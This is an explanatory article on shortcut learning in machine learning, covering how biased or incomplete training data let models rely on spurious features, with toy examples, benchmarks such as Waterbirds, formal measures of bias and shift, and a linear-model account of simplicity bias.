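# Biased training data and shortcut learning as causes of failure outside the training distribution

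## What is a shortcut, and how does a gap in the training data create one?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model reaches correct answers during training by relying on a feature that often, but not always, accompanies them. In the usual example, an image classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass learns to detect grass. It labels nearly all of those photographs correctly but misses a cow standing on a beach. The training data is part of the cause. When almost no training photograph shows a cow away from grass, or grass without a cow, a model that detects grass is right almost as often as one that detects cows, so training does little to correct it.

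A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in an example, such as an image, and returns an answer, such as "cow". Training adjusts the numbers until the answers match the correct ones (the labels) on a large set of examples, the training data. A model could do this by memorising the examples, so developers measure its accuracy on test data it has not seen. They usually obtain the test data by shuffling all the data they collected and setting part of it aside, which gives both parts the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of examples in the same proportions. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

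Shuffling a collection before splitting it puts the same coincidences in the training and test data. If 95% of the cows in the training data stand on grass, about 95% of those in the test data do too, so a model that detects grass instead of cows can pass the test. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test takes its examples from a different distribution. For shortcuts, these are mostly new or rare combinations of familiar things, such as a familiar animal in a familiar but unexpected place.

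An *attribute* is any property that can vary between examples, such as an object's shape, its colour, the background or the camera angle. A *core feature* is an attribute that determines the correct answer in the intended task. A *spurious feature* is an attribute that predicts the answer in the training data without determining it. The *intended rule* uses only core features. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when the link between that feature and the answer changes.

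### Squares and circles

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 images, each showing one square or one circle in red or blue. The label is the shape, so shape is the core feature. The images fall into four combinations of shape and colour, or cells: 475 red squares, 25 blue squares, 25 red circles and 475 blue circles. Colour is a spurious feature because it usually matches the label but doesn't define it. We can compare the rule "red means square, blue means circle" with the intended rule on several sets of images.

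| Images | Red squares | Blue squares | Red circles | Blue circles | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% | 100% |
| Balanced test | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed pairing | 25 | 475 | 475 | 25 | 5% | 100% |
| Small cells emptied | 475 | 0 | 0 | 475 | 100% | 100% |

The colour rule is the same in every row and gives the same output for any given image. Its score falls from 95% to 5% only because the proportions of the cells change. On an i.i.d. test, the rule looks like a good classifier with a few unexplained errors.

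Those errors are all on the blue squares and red circles, and the colour rule gets every one of these wrong. They are the *minority groups*, the examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. *Worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0% even on the training distribution, where average accuracy is 95%. To compute it, a tester has to know which attribute to group by and have enough images in the minority groups for a stable estimate.

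A large network would probably exceed 95% accuracy on its training data, because it can keep the colour rule and memorise the 50 exceptions. Its training accuracy would then reach 100%, but it would still classify new images by colour. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model has found the intended rule.

If we remove the 50 exceptions, the data cover only two of the four combinations, so their *combination coverage* falls from 100% to 50%. The cells for blue squares and red circles, which held 25 images each, are now *empty cells*. The colour rule got those images wrong, but without them it fits the training data as well as the shape rule does. Because the data leave the answer for each empty cell open, four rules fit perfectly: go by shape, go by colour, answer "square" only for things that are both red and square, or answer "square" for anything that is either.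 On the balanced test, these rules score 100%, 50%, 75% and 75% respectively. An i.i.d. test cannot rank them, because it has the same two empty cells.

The 950 remaining images, divided into the same two classes, could equally be used to teach a model to tell red from blue. Nothing in the data shows that whoever set the task meant shape to decide the class. The rule a network learns therefore depends on what its design and training procedure favour.

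### Waterbirds

Photographs rarely sort themselves into four countable cells, so Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of images that does. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes: an ocean or lake for water, a bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set 95% of each type of bird appears on its matching background and 5% on the other. The data set, Waterbirds, became the standard image benchmark for shortcuts. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, lists the sizes of all four training groups:

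| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that looked only at the background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95.0%, and wrong on both minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network of the time, in the ordinary way, by minimising its average error. It classified every training image correctly. On test images it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. (Their test set gives each type of bird equal numbers on land and on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. They weighted the average back to the training proportions.)

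These figures date from 2019 and describe one network, but they show that a network can base its decisions on both the bird and the background, which the toy example leaves out. A rule that used only the background would have scored 0% in the worst group, so the network had also learned a good deal about birds. It could also rely much more heavily on the background. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a few passes through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give.

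The memorising described above explains the gap between 100% accuracy on the training images and 60% on the worst test group. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that large models fitted the few waterbirds on land perfectly during training but still had their highest test error rate on that group. The pattern also appears without pasted images, as in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The label there is hair colour, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The 2019 experiments on CelebA gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

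Researchers still use Waterbirds, sometimes in harsher versions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) evaluates methods at a 95% correlation between bird and background and also at 100%, where the training set has no photographs of birds on mismatched backgrounds. The mismatched groups are also the hardest for models that never trained on the data set. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies between 35% and 53% for four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions.

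### What researchers mean by shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they collected failures from across the field and argued that they had a common structure. They classify the decision rules a model might implement by the tests those rules pass. Some rules solve the training data but fail an i.i.d. test because they have overfitted. Shortcuts also pass the i.i.d. test but fail OOD tests, while the intended solution passes both.

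They illustrated this with a small network trained on images of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned position. It did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Similarly, a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the pneumonia rate there in its predictions.

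Geirhos and colleagues argue that such failures require two things. The data must contain a feature that happens to predict the label, and the model must combine features in a way that relies on it. They also object to calling the result a failure to generalise. The star-and-moon network generalised consistently to new images, but it classified them by position, which nobody had intended.

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the idea into symbols. Write L_in for a model's expected error on the training distribution and L_out for its expected error on a different one. If θ* is the intended solution, then a shortcut θ_s satisfies

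L_in(θ_s) ≈ L_in(θ*) and L_out(θ_s) ≫ L_out(θ*).

The definition carries over to tasks without classes. One of their cases is a driving system that learns by imitating human drivers. A driver's action is almost always the same as it was a moment earlier, so the system can achieve a low training error by repeating its last action. Once a car following this rule stops at a red light, it may never start again.

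The two conditions define a shortcut by performance alone, so they cover how badly a rule does elsewhere but not why. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still lacks a single formal definition. It contrasts the definition based on generalisation with a causal one, in which a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal and therefore becomes unreliable when the process that generates the data changes. It argues that a definition should satisfy both. The causal condition matters because a model can fail outside its training distribution without having taken any shortcut.

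### Telling a shortcut from other failures

Suppose a model trained on red and blue shapes is shown a green square and classifies it as a circle. Green never occurred in training, so the model could not have learned to associate it with either label. The unfamiliar colour may have interfered with its recognition of the shape. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) call this kind of change *diversity shift*: the test data contain feature values that the training data lack, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on cartoons. In *correlation shift*, the feature values are familiar but their link with the label has changed. A blue square falls under correlation shift even if the training set contained no blue squares, because blue and square each occurred in it. The distinction matters in practice because most of the specialised training methods that Ye and colleagues compared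 beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

A low OOD score is not enough to distinguish the two. That requires a controlled change that keeps the core feature and alters only the spurious one, giving it a value the model knows from training. For example, if repainting a red square blue flips the model's answer to "circle", the model was using colour. Blurring the square's outline would test something else, because it damages the core feature, and even a model with the intended rule might then fail.

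However, altering an image can itself lower accuracy, so the test needs a control for that. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs and made two versions of each image, one with a background from another image of the same class and one with a background from a random class. Both versions carry the marks of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained on the large ImageNet collection scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Only 6 points of the total drop of about 20 were therefore due to the background's class. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet models they tested, and from 13 to 22 points for models trained on a smaller set with nine broad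 classes.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, ran the paired version on Waterbirds with two CLIP models and a related model, SigLIP. They made 23,176 composites, four for each bird, keeping the bird, its position and its size fixed. Moving a mismatched bird to its usual type of background raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and moving a matched bird away from it lowered accuracy in all 12. As a control, they swapped one scene for another of the same type, which also changed the models' scores. With prompts that named bird species, switching between land and water shifted the score gap between the two classes 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the control did. So part of the models' sensitivity to background has nothing to do with land and water, and they caution that variation between scenes and traces of the pasting limit a causal reading.

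Accuracy also depends on how far the new background departs from the usual one. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on pairings of objects and backgrounds, ordered by how dissimilar the two are in image classifiers' internal representations. Accuracy fell steadily as dissimilarity increased, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar pairings to the most dissimilar. When shown the background with the object removed, six representative models still picked the missing object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes 13.3% of the time on average. For a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose as dissimilarity increased. A swap test with one pair of backgrounds may therefore understate or overstate a model's dependence on context.

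The kind of errors a model makes can give further evidence that it uses a shortcut. With squares and circles, every wrong answer on a mismatched image is also the answer that colour predicts, so a confused model and one that relies on colour can make the same mistakes. Researchers can tell the two apart by using tasks with more possible outcomes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that act on instructions and camera images. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A and task B with cue B, and the test swaps the cues. Besides the success rate, the paper reports a shortcut rate, which is the share of all OOD episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. If the robot goes for the right object and drops it, the episode counts as a failure but not towards the shortcut rate.

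All these tests require someone to suspect the right attribute beforehand. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote from animal psychology in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint. Their apparent skill vanished when the experimenters controlled for odour, which they could do only after they suspected that the rats were using it.

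## How is a biased training distribution described formally?

In a biased training set, attributes that determine the answer are correlated with attributes that don't. For the squares and circles, a table of four cells is enough to show this. Photographs and robot recordings vary in too many ways to tabulate, so researchers describe the correlation with probabilities.

### The factor model

A convenient model comes from Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, who studied why robots trained on large collections of demonstrations often ignore their instructions. They assume that a set of underlying factors generates each input x. For a robot, these include the object, its position, the background, the camera angle and the wording of the instruction. The core factors, u, determine the correct answer y. All other factors, v, are irrelevant to it.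 For anyone who knows u, v adds no information about the answer:

p(y | x) = p(y | u).

The training data are biased when

p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) p_train(v).

The right-hand side is how often each combination would occur if u and v varied independently. Half of the 1,000 images in the example show squares and half are red, so independence would give 25% red squares and 25% blue squares. The actual shares are 47.5% and 2.5%. Because shape determines the label, colour is linked to the label as well as to shape, which makes it a spurious feature rather than merely an irrelevant factor.

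In this notation, a model has learned a shortcut if its answer changes with v while u stays the same. Biased data allow this but don't guarantee it, because the shape rule also fits the biased data.

### Measuring the bias

Mutual information measures how far two attributes are from being independent. It is the average amount, in bits, that knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about the other:

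I(u; v) = Σ p(u, v) log₂ [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ],

where the sum runs over all cells. In the example, each of the two large cells contributes 0.475 × log₂(0.475 / 0.25) ≈ 0.440, and each of the two small ones 0.025 × log₂(0.025 / 0.25) ≈ −0.083. The total is about 0.71 bits. Squares and circles are equally common, so it takes exactly 1 bit to know the shape, and colour supplies 71% of it. Without the 50 exceptions, the two remaining cells hold half the images each and the sum is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. Colour then reveals the shape completely.

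Attributes with many values can share more bits than attributes with two, so Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information by the average entropy of the two attributes, where entropy is the uncertainty about one attribute taken alone. The result, 2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)), lies between 0 and 1. For the squares and circles, both entropies are 1 bit, so the normalised values are still 0.71 and 1. The group sizes of Waterbirds give lower values, about 0.54 bits before normalisation and 0.67 after, even though the background also predicts the bird correctly in 95% of those images. Always answering "landbird" would already be right for 77% of that training set, so the background adds less information.

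Mutual information has no sign. The training distribution and the reversed pairing both score 0.71 bits, although the colour rule falls from 95% to 5% between them. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, use a measure that does register the reversal. They work on fairness, where the attribute z is something like gender or race, and they describe bias by the Pearson correlation between z and the label y. When both take the values 0 and 1, it equals

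ρ = [p(1,1) p(0,0) − p(1,0) p(0,1)] / √[p(y=1) p(y=0) p(z=1) p(z=0)].

For the squares and circles, ρ is 0.9 in training, 0 in the balanced test and −0.9 in the reversed test. Roh and colleagues call any difference in ρ between two distributions a correlation shift.

### Correlated cells and empty cells

A strong correlation and an empty cell are different defects, and a data set can have either without the other. Suppose a data set has 500 red squares, no blue squares, 250 red circles and 250 blue circles. The mutual information is only 0.31 bits, less than half its value in the original example, but one of the four cells is empty. The colour rule fails on the 250 red circles. The shape rule still fits perfectly, and so does a rule that answers "square" only for things that are both red and square. These two rules give different answers for blue squares, which are missing from the data.

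The general argument takes a few lines. Let S be the set of filled cells, and let f and h be two rules that give the same answer in every cell of S. Write ℓ for the penalty on an answer, which is 0 if the answer is right and positive if it is wrong. The training error of f is

E(f) = Σ p_train(u, v) ℓ(f(u, v), y(u)), summed over the cells in S.

Cells outside S have p_train(u, v) = 0, so they add nothing to the sum. Inside S the two rules agree, so each term is the same for f and h, which gives E(f) = E(h).

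Nothing in this argument depends on the penalty chosen or on the number of images. It also covers any method that gives some training examples more weight than others, because zero times any weight is still zero. With k possible answers and m empty cells, k^m rules share the lowest error. That gives the four rules for the emptied table of squares and circles, and two for the table with one gap. (For real photographs, where the images within a cell differ, the argument applies to models that agree on every image the filled cells could produce.)

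Alexander D'Amour and colleagues use the term *underspecification* when a training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

A thin cell is different, because even its few images make the training error lower for a network that uses shape than for one that uses colour. If a network relies on colour anyway, it does so because of how it learns.

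### Types of shift between training and test

Bias in the training data causes errors only when the test data differ, so researchers also classify the differences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, study *subpopulation shift*, in which the proportions of groups change between training and use. They describe an input by its core features x_core and its other attributes a, and apply Bayes' theorem:

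P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to stay the same in training and test. The second factor reflects any bias in the attributes, and the third reflects any bias in how common the classes are. Four basic types of shift follow from the last two factors.

| Type | What is unusual about the training data | Version with squares and circles |
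|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one label | 475 red and 25 blue squares, 25 red and 475 blue circles |
| Attribute imbalance | An attribute value is rare in every class | 450 red and 50 blue images of each shape |
| Class imbalance | A label is rare | 900 squares and 100 circles, half of each red |
| Attribute generalisation | An attribute value in the test data is missing | Red and blue shapes in training, green ones in the test |

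The original example involves only spurious correlation, because its two colours are equally common, and so are its two shapes. Real data sets usually combine several types. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds under the first three.

If shape determines the label without exception, the label adds no information about colour beyond what shape already gives. The second factor in their formula, P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core), is then 1, and an ideal classifier would ignore colour. Colour helps only when the evidence about shape is incomplete, for instance because the outline is blurred or the model extracts shape poorly. Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation in practice with the normalised mutual information between attribute and label.

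They then compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. In the hardest setting, with no information about the attributes, existing methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little under attribute imbalance and did worse than ordinary training under attribute generalisation. One of the most successful methods, DFR, trains a network normally and then retrains only its final classifier on balanced data. It raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds, and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with unbalanced classes. On Living17, whose test set contains groups that the training set lacks, accuracy fell from 27.7% to 26.3%. The argument about empty cells is one reason to expect this, since rebalancing cannot give weight to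 a group with no examples.

Yang and colleagues also warn against judging models by worst-group accuracy alone. On the data sets they examined, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning a larger share of their predictions of some class were wrong. In medical diagnosis, that could mean many false alarms.

The distinction that Ye and colleagues draw between diversity shift and correlation shift has a formula too. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution and z the value of an irrelevant feature. For discrete features such as colour,

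D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values z that occur in only one of the two distributions,

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over values z that occur in both.

Half the images are red in both the original training set and the balanced test set, but the share of red images that are squares is 95% in training and 50% in the test. The inner sum for red is |0.95 − 0.5| + |0.05 − 0.5| = 0.9, and the sum for blue is the same, so D_cor = ½ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45. The next table compares this value with those for two other cases.

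| Training data | Test data | D_div | D_cor | Type in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 5% exceptions | Balanced | 0 | 0.45 | Spurious correlation |
| No exceptions | Balanced | 0 | 0.50 | Spurious correlation and attribute generalisation |
| With 5% exceptions | All shapes green | 1 | 0 | Attribute generalisation |

The two schemes treat empty cells differently. Ye and colleagues class a blue square as a case of correlation shift whether or not the training set contained any. Yang and colleagues describe attribute generalisation as the case where an attribute is missing altogether, but their indicator counts any group that appears in the test set and not in the training set, which includes blue squares when the training set has none. Their indicator is more useful for determining what a model can learn from training, because D_cor barely changes between the first two rows,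 from 0.45 to 0.50, although the training data favour the shape rule over the colour rule only in the first.

Nobody can list every irrelevant feature of a photograph, so Ye and colleagues estimate both shifts indirectly. They train a network to tell training images from test images, then compute the shifts from the features it learns to use. They found that most benchmarks had almost entirely one kind of shift. They also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a variant that looks virtually the same to people but on which networks do noticeably worse. They add that the size of a shift does not measure how hard it is to handle.

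*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates these two shifts to older statistical terms. It treats diversity shift as a generalisation of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. It treats correlation shift as a *latent shift*, because a hidden variable correlates with both the labels and some of the features.

### Causal descriptions

Counting how often attributes occur together does not show why they do. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, distinguish two ways attributes can become correlated without one causing the other. In *confounding*, a common cause influences both. For example, book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book reviews may also get more helpfulness votes. Positive wording then predicts helpfulness, even if it doesn't make a review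 more helpful. In *selection*, the correlation arises from which examples enter the data. For example, a dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict a film's score within the dataset.

Either process could have produced the squares and circles. Perhaps one illustrator likes red and draws mostly squares, while another likes blue and draws mostly circles. Or perhaps someone started with 475 images in each cell and threw away 450 blue squares and 450 red circles. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of selection in data about people. A collection process randomly discards some positive examples from a disadvantaged group, and a model trained on the rest predicts mostly negative outcomes for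 that group. The discarding depends only on the group and the label, so the examples left in a cell are still typical of it. Giving them more weight can restore the original proportions, unless the whole cell was discarded.

Veitch and colleagues also state precisely what it means for a model not to depend on an attribute. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

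f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For the squares and circles, this means giving the same answer after the shape changes color. A model that always answers "square" would also pass this test. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore discusses such invariance tests alongside *sensitivity tests*, which make the smallest change that should flip the correct answer, such as redrawing a red square as a red circle.

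Ordinary data sets do not contain each image together with a repainted version, so researchers cannot observe counterfactual invariance in them directly. Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that every invariant predictor must meet on ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. A film reviewer has a star rating in mind and writes a text to explain it, so the label causes the input. The predictions must then be independent of Z among examples with the same label. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so there the input causes the label. In this case, if confounding alone produced the link between Z and the label, the predictions must be independent of Z across all examples.

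In the squares and circles example, if the illustrators receive a label and then draw the shape, the label causes the input. The condition to check is then that a model answers "square" equally often for red squares and blue squares. The shape rule passes because it answers "square" for 100% of both, while the colour rule fails because it does so for 100% of the red squares and 0% of the blue ones. The other condition would require the answer "square" to be equally common for all red images and all blue images. The shape rule fails this condition on the biased data because it answers "square" for 95% of the red images and 5% of the blue ones. A penalty based on this condition would therefore push training away from the intended rule.

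Veitch and colleagues found a comparable effect with Amazon reviews. They trained the language model BERT with one penalty or the other, then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap, while the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive in data where the label caused the text.

Even the matching condition can fail to exclude the colour rule when cells are empty. If every square in the data is red, there are no blue squares to compare with, so the colour rule satisfies the condition. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the invariant predictor with the lowest training error also performs best in the worst case among distributions with the same causal structure. One assumption is *overlap*: any value of Z that occurs with one label must also occur with another. The table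 with two empty cells violates this assumption, since red occurs only with "square" and blue only with "circle".

### Can statistics alone define "spurious"?

The causal account requires someone to decide which attributes should not matter, which Veitch and colleagues call a judgement about the particular problem. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a criterion for language that needs no such judgement. They argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between the label and a single simple feature, such as a word, is spurious. They call a task without such correlations a *competency problem*. In a competency problem with two labels, each word would occur equally often with each label.

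Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader considers the context. They accept that a system built only to sort film reviews should use the correlation between "amazing" and praise. But they want a system that understands how language expresses sentiment, and they regard the correlation as a distraction from that aim.

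To show how such correlations arise, they model a person who draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever a certain word appears with the label 0, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Among the collected examples with that word, the share with label 1 is then

p(y = 1 | word) = 1 / (2 − r),

which is one half for r = 0, two thirds for r = 0.5 and 1 for r = 1. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias as it was. It only makes smaller deviations statistically detectable.

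Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found very many significant correlations between words and labels, even for common words such as "for" and "to". A model trained on SNLI had learned these correlations. Given only a single word, it assigned a label between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points more probability, on average, if the word was strongly associated with that label in the data than if it was weakly associated. This is good evidence that slight correlations influence models, but it doesn't settle whether all of them are errors. Several replies appeared the following year.

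In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses the example "the pizza was amazing" and supposes that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Gardner and colleagues' criterion treats the two words the same way.

He then uses a toy grammar to show that being uninformative and being causally irrelevant are independent properties. Positive reviews of pizza and negative reviews of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. For α = 0.9 these are 47.5% and 2.5%, the same probabilities as in the example of the squares and circles. The food predicts the sentiment, but changing the food would not change the sentiment. The correlation is therefore spurious under both views.

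The two definitions differ in how they treat negation. Suppose a dataset contains four equally common sentences, in which a dish "is" or "isn't" either "delicious" or "disappointing". Each of these words occurs in one positive and one negative sentence, so no single word predicts the sentiment, and the data meet the standard of Gardner and colleagues. Yet swapping "is" for "isn't", or "delicious" for "disappointing", always reverses the sentiment. If negation becomes slightly less common, some of the words start to correlate with the label, although nobody would call the data biased for that reason. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation between a feature and the label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, and that identifying the harmful correlations requires domain knowledge.

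*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) objects to both standards, uninformativeness and invariance. It separates features that have no bearing on the label from features that the label depends on but that do not determine it alone, like "isn't" in the four sentences. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks and that neither standard is right for it. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends the reasoning of Gardner and colleagues to combinations of words. A model that can exploit single words can also exploit some combinations, so these should count as spurious too. In the four sentences, however, the combination of verb and adjective carries the whole meaning, so balancing the combinations as well would leave nothing to learn.

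The squares and circles support Eisenstein's conclusion. When two cells are empty, swapping the names of shape and colour leaves the distribution unchanged, so any definition based only on the distribution must classify both features as spurious or neither. With the 50 exceptions, statistics can distinguish the features, because shape predicts the label in every case and colour in 95%. But this difference shows only which feature predicts better. If 10% of the labels were wrong and colour matched the label rather than the shape, colour would predict the label better than shape, even though colour is the spurious feature.

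### Four meanings of "more diverse data"

People who recommend more diverse data may mean any of four changes. The table shows each change applied to the version of the example with two empty cells.

| Change | Red squares | Blue squares | Red circles | Blue circles | Other colours | Filled cells | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 0 | 0 | 475 | – | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |
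| More images per cell | 4,750 | 0 | 0 | 4,750 | – | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |
| More filled cells | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | – | 4 of 4 | 0.71 bits |
| More colours, each with one shape | 475 | 0 | 0 | 475 | 475 green squares, 475 yellow circles | 4 of 8 | 1 bit |
| One more colour, with both shapes | 475 | 0 | 0 | 475 | 475 green squares, 475 green circles | 4 of 6 | 0.5 bits |
| A second source with the same pairing | 950 | 0 | 0 | 950 | – | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |
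| A second source with the opposite pairing | 475 | 475 | 475 | 475 | – | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |

Adding images to the filled cells changes neither the coverage nor the mutual information, in line with the formula of Gardner and colleagues. It can still help when the minority cells contain few images, since 250 exceptions are harder to memorise than 25. The new images may also vary in position, size or lighting, which this table does not record. In a table that included those attributes, the same images might fill new cells.

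Filling cells is the only one of the four changes that directly reduces the underdetermination. Even a few images in each mismatched cell make the colour rule wrong on part of the training data. But each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. Ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 combinations, so the practical question is how many of them a data set must cover.

New attribute values can weaken a shortcut, but they can also preserve or create one. If green appears only on squares and yellow only on circles, the data look more varied, but colour still predicts the label perfectly. The normalised measure misleadingly falls from 1 to 0.67, because four colours have more entropy than two. If green appears on both shapes, colour doesn't help with the green images, and a model has to learn something about shape. Even then, a rule that used shape for green images and colour for all others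 would fit perfectly. Xing and colleagues found in robots that adding a third object, filmed from both camera angles, removed a shortcut, while adding camera angles that were each tied to a single task created one.

Adding data from a new source, such as a second laboratory, can cause any of these changes. It can also create a correlation that neither source had. Suppose one laboratory photographs 475 squares under red light and another photographs 475 circles under blue light. Shape and colour do not vary within either collection, so their mutual information is zero in each. The merged collection has 475 red squares and 475 blue circles, which gives the table with two empty cells and one bit of mutual information.

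## Why does training settle on the shortcut when the intended rule also fits?

Networks often rely on a shortcut even when the intended rule fits the training data as well or better. This is partly due to *simplicity bias*, the tendency to learn simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones.

Most networks learn by gradient descent. Their adjustable numbers, or weights, start at small random values. Each step changes every weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. A feature that reduces the error quickly therefore gains influence early. Once it has removed most of the error, little is left to drive the learning of other features.

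### A linear model with two features

The smallest model that shows this has two inputs. Let the label y be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let a be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Colour agrees with shape in a share α of the images. The model receives two numbers instead of pixels:

x_c = β_c y and x_s = β_s a.

The strengths β_c and β_s represent how prominent each feature is in the input. For example, a background usually fills more of a photograph than a bird does. The model's output is f = w_c x_c + w_s x_s, and it predicts "square" when f is positive. Training starts with both weights at zero and minimises the average of ½(y − f)².

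Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of (y − f) times that weight's input. At the start f = 0, so the first gradients (with the sign that reduces the error) are

for w_c: E[y x_c] = β_c E[y²] = β_c,

for w_s: E[y x_s] = β_s E[y a] = β_s [α − (1 − α)] = β_s (2α − 1).

The product ya is 1 when colour and shape agree and −1 when they disagree, so it averages to the factor 2α − 1, where α is the fraction of examples in which they agree. A spurious feature that agrees with the label half the time therefore gets no push, and one that always agrees gets the full β_s.

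These gradients describe how fast the weights grow. Each weight's contribution to the output grows at a different rate, because the model multiplies the weight by its input again. The core part of the output, w_c x_c, grows at a rate of β_c², and the spurious part at β_s²(2α − 1). The table gives both rates for β_s = 2 and β_c = 1.

| Agreement α | Growth of w_c | Growth of w_s | Growth of core part of output | Growth of spurious part | First answers on the minority groups |
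|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 3.6 | Wrong |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | Right |

In the minority groups, the core and spurious parts push the output in opposite directions. At 95% agreement the output moves towards the wrong answer at a rate of 3.6 − 1 = 2.6, and at 55% it moves towards the right one at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Between 62.5% and 75% agreement, the faster-growing weight is not the one whose part of the output grows faster. At 70%, for example, the spurious weight grows more slowly than the core weight (0.8 against 1), but the spurious part of the output grows faster (1.6 against 1). The weights alone would therefore suggest that the model begins with shape, although its first answers follow colour.

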